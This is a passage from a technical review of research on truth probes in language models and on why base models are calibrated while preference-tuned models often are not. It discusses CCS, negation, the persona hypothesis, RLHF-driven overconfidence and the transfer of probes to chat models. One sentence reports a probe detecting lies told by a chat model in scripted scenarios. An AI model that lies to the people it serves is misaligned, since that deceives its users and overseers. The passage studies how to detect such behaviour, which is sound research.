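Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions satisfies them. If a property h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express such a property or that training will produce one that does, so experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

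Most of those experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind. In the first, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. CCS and two standard clustering methods had previously separated positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Some of those probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

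In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes recovered her opinion, and their output depended little on the review itself. An instruction-tuned version of T5 gave similar results, but the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

The prompts in the third experiment did not state Alice's opinion of the text to be classified. They included solved examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

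These results do not establish that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second experiment a probe could detect only whether the final "positive" or "negative" repeats Alice's word. The company texts rule out that shortcut, but a probe could still detect the most likely continuation, which after several wrong answers about companies is another wrong answer.

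A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answer, but it wasn't the most prominent difference between them. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the researcher has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues had noticed that simply searching for the direction of greatest variation did nearly as well as CCS (70.1% against 71.2%), and took this as a sign that truth is prominent in language models. Farquhar and colleagues took it as a sign that the consistency conditions contribute little to CCS's performance.

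They expect more sophisticated conditions to have the same problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Labels avoid the problem of prominence, but people can only label questions they can already answer.

### Labeled probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements labelled true or false. The statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Their probe, a small four-layer neural network, read the activations of OPT-6.7b, a base model from Meta. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning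 facts about one topic. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the result on the same model and on Llama 2 7B, with the highest accuracy in the middle layers.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a larger base model. Accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the topic and layer. They also negated some statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In the fourth-to-last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 0.82 to 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labeled company statements with negations to the training data raised accuracy only to 0.57.

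A probe that detects only whether a subject and an attribute belong together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do, would give a statement and its negation the same label. With 0.82 accuracy on the original statements, it would score about 0.18 on the negations. The actual score of 0.37, which is also below chance, suggests that the probe relied heavily, but not entirely, on something of this kind.

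Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question, and they think tracking the truth would help a system with many tasks. They object that labels can't distinguish truth from another property that fits the labels equally well, such as being commonly believed. Requiring a probe's answers to be logically consistent doesn't help much, since common beliefs are mostly consistent too.

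Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their negations or opposites. They tested probes on Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Training on statements together with their opposites generally made probes more accurate on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its "smaller than" counterpart, classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

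They also tested whether such probes merely detect probable text. They trained comparison probes on passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The comparison probes did well on the Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets such as the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89. The truth probes did well on both kinds of dataset, so they can't be detecting only probability.

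Marks and Tegmark call their difference-of-means probe, with direction θ, the mass-mean probe. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, they score an activation x by θ · Σ⁻¹x instead of θ · x, where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. This gives less weight to variation unrelated to truth. They still treat θ itself as the candidate for the model's truth direction.

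Their plots revealed a complication. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false city statements separated in one direction and their negations in the opposite one. In later layers the two directions stood at right angles, and later still they lined up. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a compact description of such patterns. They model an activation as

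x = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a second direction whose meaning flips under negation. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the lengths of the vectors determine how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will do:

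- If t_P is longer, the product is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards.
- If the lengths are equal, the directions are at right angles and the probe can only guess.
- If t_G is longer, the probe works on negated statements too, though less well.

The first case matches the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but only roughly, because their probes weren't linear. Taken in order, the three cases match the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers.

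Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to estimate t_G separately. The classifier that *Truth is Universal* built this way labeled simple statements with 94% accuracy. In 52 scripted scenarios, it also detected lies told by the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The two-dimensional pattern appeared in the Llama 3 8B base model and in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families. Later studies tested whether a direction from a base model also works in the chat model trained from it.

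Other researchers have confirmed that truth probes can handle negation. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the same estimator to the released Qwen3-32B and got an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 fine-tuned versions of that model, the unchanged direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that a nonlinear probe trained and tested on negated statements did as well as one trained and tested on the original statements. They attributed the earlier failures to the trained probes rather than to the model's representations.

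It is less clear whether t_G is a single feature. In an online discussion of the work, a reader suggested that t_G might be a blend of several features, which could stop agreeing with each other on unfamiliar data such as French text. Bürger replied that the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and the lying scenarios, but accepted that this didn't rule out a blend and that many more kinds of data needed testing.

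### Pushing along the direction

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the model stores a statement's truth. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to label the statement true or false. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The replacements that changed the label most were at the statement's last word and the period after it, apart from those at the city's name and the final prediction.

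They took their probes' directions from these positions and shifted the model's activations along them while it labeled Spanish translations. The table shows the effect on their scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The first three directions come from city statements and their negations, and the last comes from the probable and improbable text.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
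|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mass-mean, probable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All the truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect. The direction in the last row came from text with no true or false statements, yet it produced more than half of the full effect in three of the four tests, which counts against the claim that the effect identifies truth. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would help to separate the effects of truth and probability.

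### Statements in context

Most of these probes score statements in isolation. *Truth-value judgment in language models*, by Schouten and colleagues, examined how the sentences before a statement affect its score. In one prompt, the reader is looking at a picture, "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of it, and "The children are wet" is also correct. A probe that tracks truth should give the second claim a higher score because of the first. The researchers compared this score with the scores when the premise was absent, marked incorrect, unrelated, or replaced with random characters.

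If the model accepts what the text asserts, marking a premise incorrect should remove or reverse that premise's support for the conclusion. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the marking should make no difference. Both responses are reasonable, but no probe can satisfy both standards, so the researchers scored probes against each one separately.

Four kinds of probe, tested on Llama 2 base models and on OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, gave scores that generally responded to relevant premises. But the scores also changed after unrelated premises and random characters, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The type of error varied with the layer, the data and the kind of model. Shifting a premise's activation along the truth direction changed the score of the conclusion that followed, so the model seems to use the direction when drawing inferences within a text.

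It is reasonable for a probe to respond to relevant context. A reader needs the description of the picture to judge whether the children are wet, so a direction that handles such sentences must represent something like truth according to the text so far. The problem is sensitivity to irrelevant premises, because a probe's score for a sentence may partly reflect unrelated text that came before it. Two models can differ in this sensitivity even if they store the same facts.

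### Which kind of source is speaking

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models infer a kind of speaker even when the prompt doesn't name a character like Alice. Pretraining text comes from sources that vary widely in reliability. Sources that are right about one topic tend to be right about others, and they may share features such as a formal style. Inferring which kind of source wrote a passage helps a model predict the next words, so it could learn to represent a "truthful persona". On this hypothesis, a truth probe detects what sort of source would make the statement.

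Evidence from Alpaca, a LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning, supports the idea. A linear probe that saw only a question from TruthfulQA could predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.65. This is modestly better than guessing, and the probe might partly detect how hard the question is. The same possibility arose for P(IK).

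The other result came from fine-tuning Alpaca further. Training on truthful answers raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia gave 24%, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to say "no" without any persona. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

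To test the role of the training data, they built an artificial world of arithmetic. Each equation names one of four agents, an operator, two numbers and a result. Every operator has two interpretations, for instance addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. They then trained small models from scratch on two versions of this world:

- **With a truthful group:** agents A and B use the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D at most 20% of the time.
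- **Without one:** each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so being right about one operator says little about the others.

The researchers trained probes at the equals sign to predict whether the model was about to give the true result, using half of the operators for training and the other half for testing. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful group, whether there were 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. With a truthful group, the models also generalized to new agents they had seen use only some of the operators. The more truthful an agent had been, the more probability the models gave to the true result on the remaining operators. Without a truthful group, these probabilities varied widely.

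The experiment supports the claim that a general truthfulness feature requires sources that are consistently reliable or unreliable, but it can't show that the feature represents truth. The researchers chose the "true" interpretations at random, and the data are symmetric between the two groups. If they had swapped the labels, the same model would have contained an equally good feature for the opposite notion of truth. The model learned which agents belong to the same group. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the persona in real language models captures truth or only the surface features of truthful writing.

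Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduced the hypothesis to a simpler claim, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. Of the event mentions with a definite status in a corpus of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% as false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions would be false in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is only indirect evidence, because an article can truthfully report that an event never happened.

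They then trained a one-layer model on sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random. The model can predict the second fact better by using whether the first is correct. This can lower its loss by up to 1 bit per sequence if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the model first memorized the facts and then, more slowly, developed a direction separating true sequences from false ones. In this setting, "true" means the answer that most often accompanies a subject in the training data. If that answer were a popular misconception, the same mechanism would presumably classify it as true.

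### Unfamiliar wording

If truth probes depend partly on how a reliable source writes, rewording a statement without changing its meaning should weaken them. Haller and colleagues tested this in ten models, mostly chat models, by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranging them to sound like Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token penalty. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

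They refitted their probes on each altered version, so a fall in accuracy couldn't come from applying an old probe to new text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on the original simple statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, for linear probes, nonlinear probes and the model's own P(True). The same happened on MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. For the nonlinear probe, AUROC fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and barely fell in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It fell about as steeply on MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly as on the whole set.

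Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. Some of the decline may instead come from lost information, since a typo in the name of a chemical element can remove what is needed to judge the statement. The effect of translation is harder to explain this way, because translation barely raised perplexity yet reduced AUROC more, relative to perplexity, than the other changes did. Errors by the translation program could account for part of that reduction.

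The decline also doesn't show that probes detect familiarity. Perplexity here describes a whole altered dataset, with true and false statements together, while the decline is in the separation between them. The result does call for caution when comparing checkpoints, because a bare sentence may be ordinary text to a base model but unusual input to a chat model trained on templates. A difference in probe accuracy can therefore come from the format alone.

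## Why base models are calibrated and tuned models often are not, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's plot showing that the GPT-4 base model was nearly perfectly calibrated puzzled some readers. In online discussions, they pointed out that people are poorly calibrated and that a base model learns by imitating what people write. They reasoned that if people who say they are 90% sure are often wrong, a model that imitates them well should be overconfident too.

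Part of the explanation is that the question conflates two measures of confidence: the confidence a model states in words and the probabilities it assigns to tokens. When a base model writes "I'm 90% sure", it is imitating people, and the figure may be no more reliable than theirs. Its token probabilities come from training on next-token prediction, which pushes them towards the frequencies in the training text. If the model can narrow a certain kind of exam question down to B or C but no further, training pushes its probabilities towards how often the text gives each answer across all questions of that kind. These probabilities can be calibrated even if the people who wrote the text were not, as long as the text usually gives the right answer.

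That explains calibration on a single answer letter but not on answers written out in words, because the penalty applies to one token at a time and doesn't measure what a whole answer means. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation for why calibration should also appear at the level of meaning.

### Miscalibration as a missed saving

Their measure is sampled confidence. In symbols, let p(z | x) be the probability that the model responds to question x with the text z, and let B be a rule that sorts responses into classes by meaning. The probability of a class k is the total over all its wordings:

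π(k) = sum of p(z | x) over every z with B(z) = k

The most probable class is k\*, and its probability is c. The model is calibrated if, among questions with the same c, the reference answer falls in k\* in a fraction c of cases. The rule B can group answers in any way, such as by length or language, and a model may be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

Now suppose a model is miscalibrated. On questions where its leading answer has a probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. There is an easy way to improve the model: on those questions, scale down every wording of the leading answer by the same factor until the total is 0.6, and scale the rest up. This lowers the average penalty by

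0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

per question. The saving is small, but pretraining consists of collecting small savings. A well-trained base model should already have found this one.

The theorem at the center of the paper makes the link exact. A reweighting changes the model's distribution to

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if z is in class k\*, and p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

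where τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. For every model, every grouping B and every distribution of questions with reference answers y, two statements are equivalent:

- The model is perfectly calibrated under B.
- No choice of τ lowers the average penalty, so E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p′(y | x)] for all τ.

The proof starts with very weak reweighting, where the average penalty changes at a rate of E[τ(c) × (c − r)], with r equal to 1 when the leading answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. This rate is zero for every τ exactly when accuracy equals c at each level of confidence. The penalty is also convex in the strength of the reweighting, so if weak reweighting doesn't reduce it, stronger reweighting won't either. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if reweighting can barely improve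 it.

The theorem holds regardless of how the model was produced, but it does not establish whether pretraining finds these reductions in loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption by showing that training a somewhat larger network to the lowest loss in its family removes the gains that small networks could have added. Nobody has proved the assumption for real language models.

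### Predicting an answer before writing it

A reweighting may not be easy to learn, because the model writes one token at a time and has to make the adjustment as it goes. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might begin its response with "Paris" 35% of the time, "Rome" 15% and "The" 50%. If 70% of the responses that begin with "The" go on to name Paris, the total probability of Paris is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. To lower it to 0.6 by reweighting, the model must open with "Paris" 30% of the time and "Rome" 20%, leave "The" at 50%, and then name Paris in 60% of the responses that begin with "The".

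Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general recipe for this. The model multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) × g

and rescales. Here g is the chance that a response continued with that token will end up in the leading class. In the example exp(τ(c)) is about 0.643, which gives factors of 0.643 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0.75 for "The". The arithmetic is trivial for a network that has c and g available. But c is a fact about the model's own complete answers, and the model needs it before the first token.

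The predictions depend mostly on that last condition. A base model should be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. The recipe shows only that a small circuit could carry out the adjustment, and it is a conjecture that the model will learn to do so in training.

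The argument also applies, strictly, only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues treat pretraining as broad enough to include ordinary trivia and school mathematics, but they make an exception for TruthfulQA, where the reference answers contradict what people often write. Miscalibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with the theory, but the good calibration that Anthropic's researchers reported on it in 2022, when the model could see the options, seems consistent too. The test therefore can't do much to confirm or refute the theory. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model that fits those documents will favor it with high confidence, and will be scored as overconfident against an answer key written by experts.

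### The tests

To test the predictions, the Apple group ran more than 650 evaluations on base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K, the harder OpenMathInstruct, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose makers chose factual questions that were difficult for GPT models. Each prompt contained five solved examples. For every question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) written reasoning followed by an answer. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

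Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. The sentence prompts deliberately varied the phrasing of the examples, which gave the models many ways to word the same answer, but this had little effect on calibration. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size, so that trend may have more to do with handling lettered options than with estimating how reliable an answer is.

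Base models were much less well calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. On OpenMathInstruct, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a calibration error of 0.03 or less when it answered directly and about 0.20 when it reasoned first. Surprisingly, the base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 worked solutions to a question reach the right number and the other 20 go wrong in various ways, the confidence is 0.6. But on GSM8K the most common answer is almost always right, so accuracy among such questions is close to 1. Moving probability towards the majority answer would lower the penalty, but to do that from the first token, the model would need to predict where its reasoning would end up, and a model that could do that would have little need to reason first.

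This explanation can be checked without an answer key. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three styles, the researchers trained a small LoRA adapter to produce the base model's final answers directly from a GSM8K question. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution remained from the model's real one. The base model was well calibrated where the adapter came close and poorly calibrated where it didn't.

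The correlation is based on only 15 points from one dataset, and much of it comes from the contrast between direct answers and written reasoning, which the researchers already expected to differ. The most informative point is the smallest model answering in sentences. It belonged to a group that should have been calibrated, but its adapter performed poorly and it was poorly calibrated. The theory would lead us to expect this if half a billion parameters are too few to predict the answer inside a varied sentence.

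### Which kinds of training the argument covers

The argument depends on the next-token penalty, which SFT shares with pretraining. DPO, RLHF and RLVR optimize other objectives, which don't particularly favor a calibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but doesn't rule it out.

A reward for right answers favors certainty, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint only limits the effect. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of that movement. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), the same form of reweighting as in the theorem. Suppose that on some set of questions the SFT model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, that each answer is right that often, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. The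 expected rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.2, the odds of the leading answer are multiplied by exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4, and rise from 7:3 to about 17:1. Its probability rises to about 0.95, but it is still right 70% of the time. The same calculation applies whether the reward comes from an automatic checker or from a reward model that tracks correctness.

In its closest look at separate training stages, the Apple group compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version after SFT (Zephyr SFT) and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated, as the theory would suggest. This comparison is cleaner than the two GPT-4 plots, but it covers only one lineage and one preference method.

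SFT can sometimes harm calibration. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning on conversations was enough to make Vicuna overconfident on multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with the theory, because fine-tuning fits a model to data that may look nothing like exam questions, and the model may also overfit. Nakkiran and colleagues use overfitting to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident when base language models aren't. They say that people training classifiers continue after the loss on held-out data starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving, while language model developers monitor that loss and stop. Making several passes over a small set of instructions is similar to training a classifier this way, and extra passes did worsen calibration in the 2023 experiments.

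*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the Tülu 3 lineage through to RLVR and counts wrong answers given with high confidence. By its main criterion, these errors reached 3.83% (852 errors) at the final RLVR checkpoint, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the DPO checkpoint's. The model's probabilities became sharper at every stage, starting with SFT, so SFT and the later methods differ less clearly in this lineage than in Mistral's. However, the count doesn't measure calibration, because a model that gives more of its answers with 95% confidence will make more errors at that level even if it is right 95% of the time.

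### Base and chat models in pairs

Most lineages have no public SFT checkpoint, so other researchers have compared base models with the finished chat models. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three such pairs on grade-school science (ARC-Easy), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option, then showed the model its chosen answer and asked for the probability, as a number between 0 and 1, that it was correct. Each cell below gives the base model's value and then the chat model's, in percent.

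| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE, option probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
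| | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Both kinds of confidence rose in all nine comparisons, but accuracy rose by three points or more in only four. The option probabilities became less well calibrated every time, by between half a point and 21 points.

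By contrast, the calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine cases. In five of those six, the base model's average stated confidence had been below its accuracy, so any increase helped. Llama on ARC-Easy is the extreme case: average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, much closer to its accuracy, which stayed at 82.2%. On MMLU, the same model's stated confidence rose from 48.2% to 91.8% with an accuracy of 68.4%, and its ECE got worse. Tuning seems to have taught the model to write high numbers, and whether that improved calibration seems to have depended on how easy the test was.

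The base models' option probabilities were calibrated, with an ECE between 0.5 and 8.4, but their stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 10.8 and 59.1. Their stated confidence was mostly too low, which isn't the error one would expect them to learn by imitating people. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it is an instruction and base models have not been trained to follow instructions.

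Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five written explanations for each question. The tuned models' explanations resembled one another more than the base models' did in every comparison. On CommonsenseQA, this held even when they compared only questions where both models chose the same answer and matched the explanations for length. Agreement among five explanations is therefore somewhat weaker evidence when they come from a chat model than from a base model.

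Rewording the question makes repeated samples less alike. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, drew 12 answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, either all from one wording or two each from six paraphrases. They measured the model's uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. They use "calibration" to mean AUROC, so their results concern ranking.

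| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but closed about half of the chat model's gap. Cox and colleagues conclude that tuning may have overfitted the chat model to particular wordings. Their measure of sensitivity, the share of the total spread that lies between paraphrases, supports this only weakly. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six answers to each, it was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. A model unaffected by wording would score about 17%, so both models were sensitive to it.

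The chat model's lower AUROC is a more serious finding than a higher ECE would be, but some of the loss may come from estimating confidence with only 12 samples. If a chat model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.97, all 12 samples will agree 89% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second, so the two questions will often tie. The sampling temperature of 0.6 makes ties even more common. The model's probabilities could therefore rank the questions correctly even when 12 samples don't separate them.

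### When calibration can be restored

If preference tuning mostly distorts the scale of a model's probabilities, it should be possible to correct them afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the distortion to "preference collapse". When 70% of raters prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would give that reply 70% of the two replies' combined probability, but tuned models give it much more. The paper suggests that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

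The evidence for the carry-over is that four tuned models were overconfident, but two of them have questionable labels. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, although Vicuna had no preference stage. It labels the Tülu model as DPO but links to the final checkpoint, which also went through RLVR.

The evidence for the repair is stronger. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical exam set, using the ordinary next-token loss on the answer letter, and compared this with fitting a temperature. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not in the training data.

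| Model | Same datasets: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy rose slightly in every case, and the models' replies to ordinary requests stayed about as good in automatic comparisons. On the same datasets, fine-tuning always worked better than adjusting the temperature. On ARC-Challenge, it was clearly better for two models and no better for the other two. The paper attributes this to knowledge of the subject matter, but the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning restores a penalty that is smallest when probabilities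 match frequencies, and it does so on the same kind of question used in the test.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also proposes a limit on how accurate a model with an ECE of zero can be. Below this threshold a model is "calibratable", meaning it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, and above it there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. According to the paper, preference-tuned models usually fall below the threshold, but heavy fine-tuning can take them above it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real network. It is also hard to see why the threshold would limit calibration in practice, since anyone who knows how often a model is right at each level of confidence can replace the confidence with that frequency without changing the answers.

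Their experiments above the supposed threshold are inconclusive. Training on the text of the questions as well as the answers raised the Tülu model's accuracy on the three datasets from 0.62 to 0.90, with an ECE of 0.088. When the researchers added a loss term that penalizes miscalibration, accuracy dropped to 0.83 and ECE was 0.090. OLMo 2 lost three points of accuracy and Mistral lost eight, also with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.60.

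## Truth probes moved from base to chat models, 2025 to 2026

Preference tuning changes the probabilities a model gives its answers, often making them more extreme. To test whether it also changes how the model represents a statement as true or false before answering, researchers can take a truth direction from a base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model trained from it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for two model families in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and concluded that tuning generally preserves the direction.

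### The base model's probe on tuned models

For Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues compared the base model with two models tuned from it, Meta's chat model and the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. Meta didn't build its chat model from the Tülu checkpoint, so the comparison shows how far each tuned model moved from the base model, not what preference tuning adds to SFT. The second family was Mistral 7B v0.3, also with base, SFT and chat models.

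The truth direction is the difference of means at the last token, in layer 12 for Llama and layer 13 for Mistral. A new statement counts as "true" if its score along that direction is above zero.

The six test sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish translations, inventors' home countries, animal classes, chemical symbols and a mixture of scientific facts. The researchers tested each set with a direction taken from the other five. The table gives accuracy in percent for the Llama models. "Own" means a probe trained on the model it is tested on.

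| Test set | Base model, own | SFT model, own | SFT model, base probe | Chat model, own | Chat model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
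| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned models as their own probes did. Its largest shortfall was 2.29 points, or about four statements, on a set of only 164 statements about animals. On the Mistral chat model, it trailed the model's own probe by at most 0.2 points and beat it by as much as 4.72 points.

Across both families, the transferred probe did better than the model's own probe in 12 of 18 comparisons. This can happen because a difference of means isn't fitted for accuracy, and both probes are tested on a kind of statement that wasn't used to build either one. Gaps of a few points either way are therefore unsurprising, and the design can't detect small changes in the probe direction.

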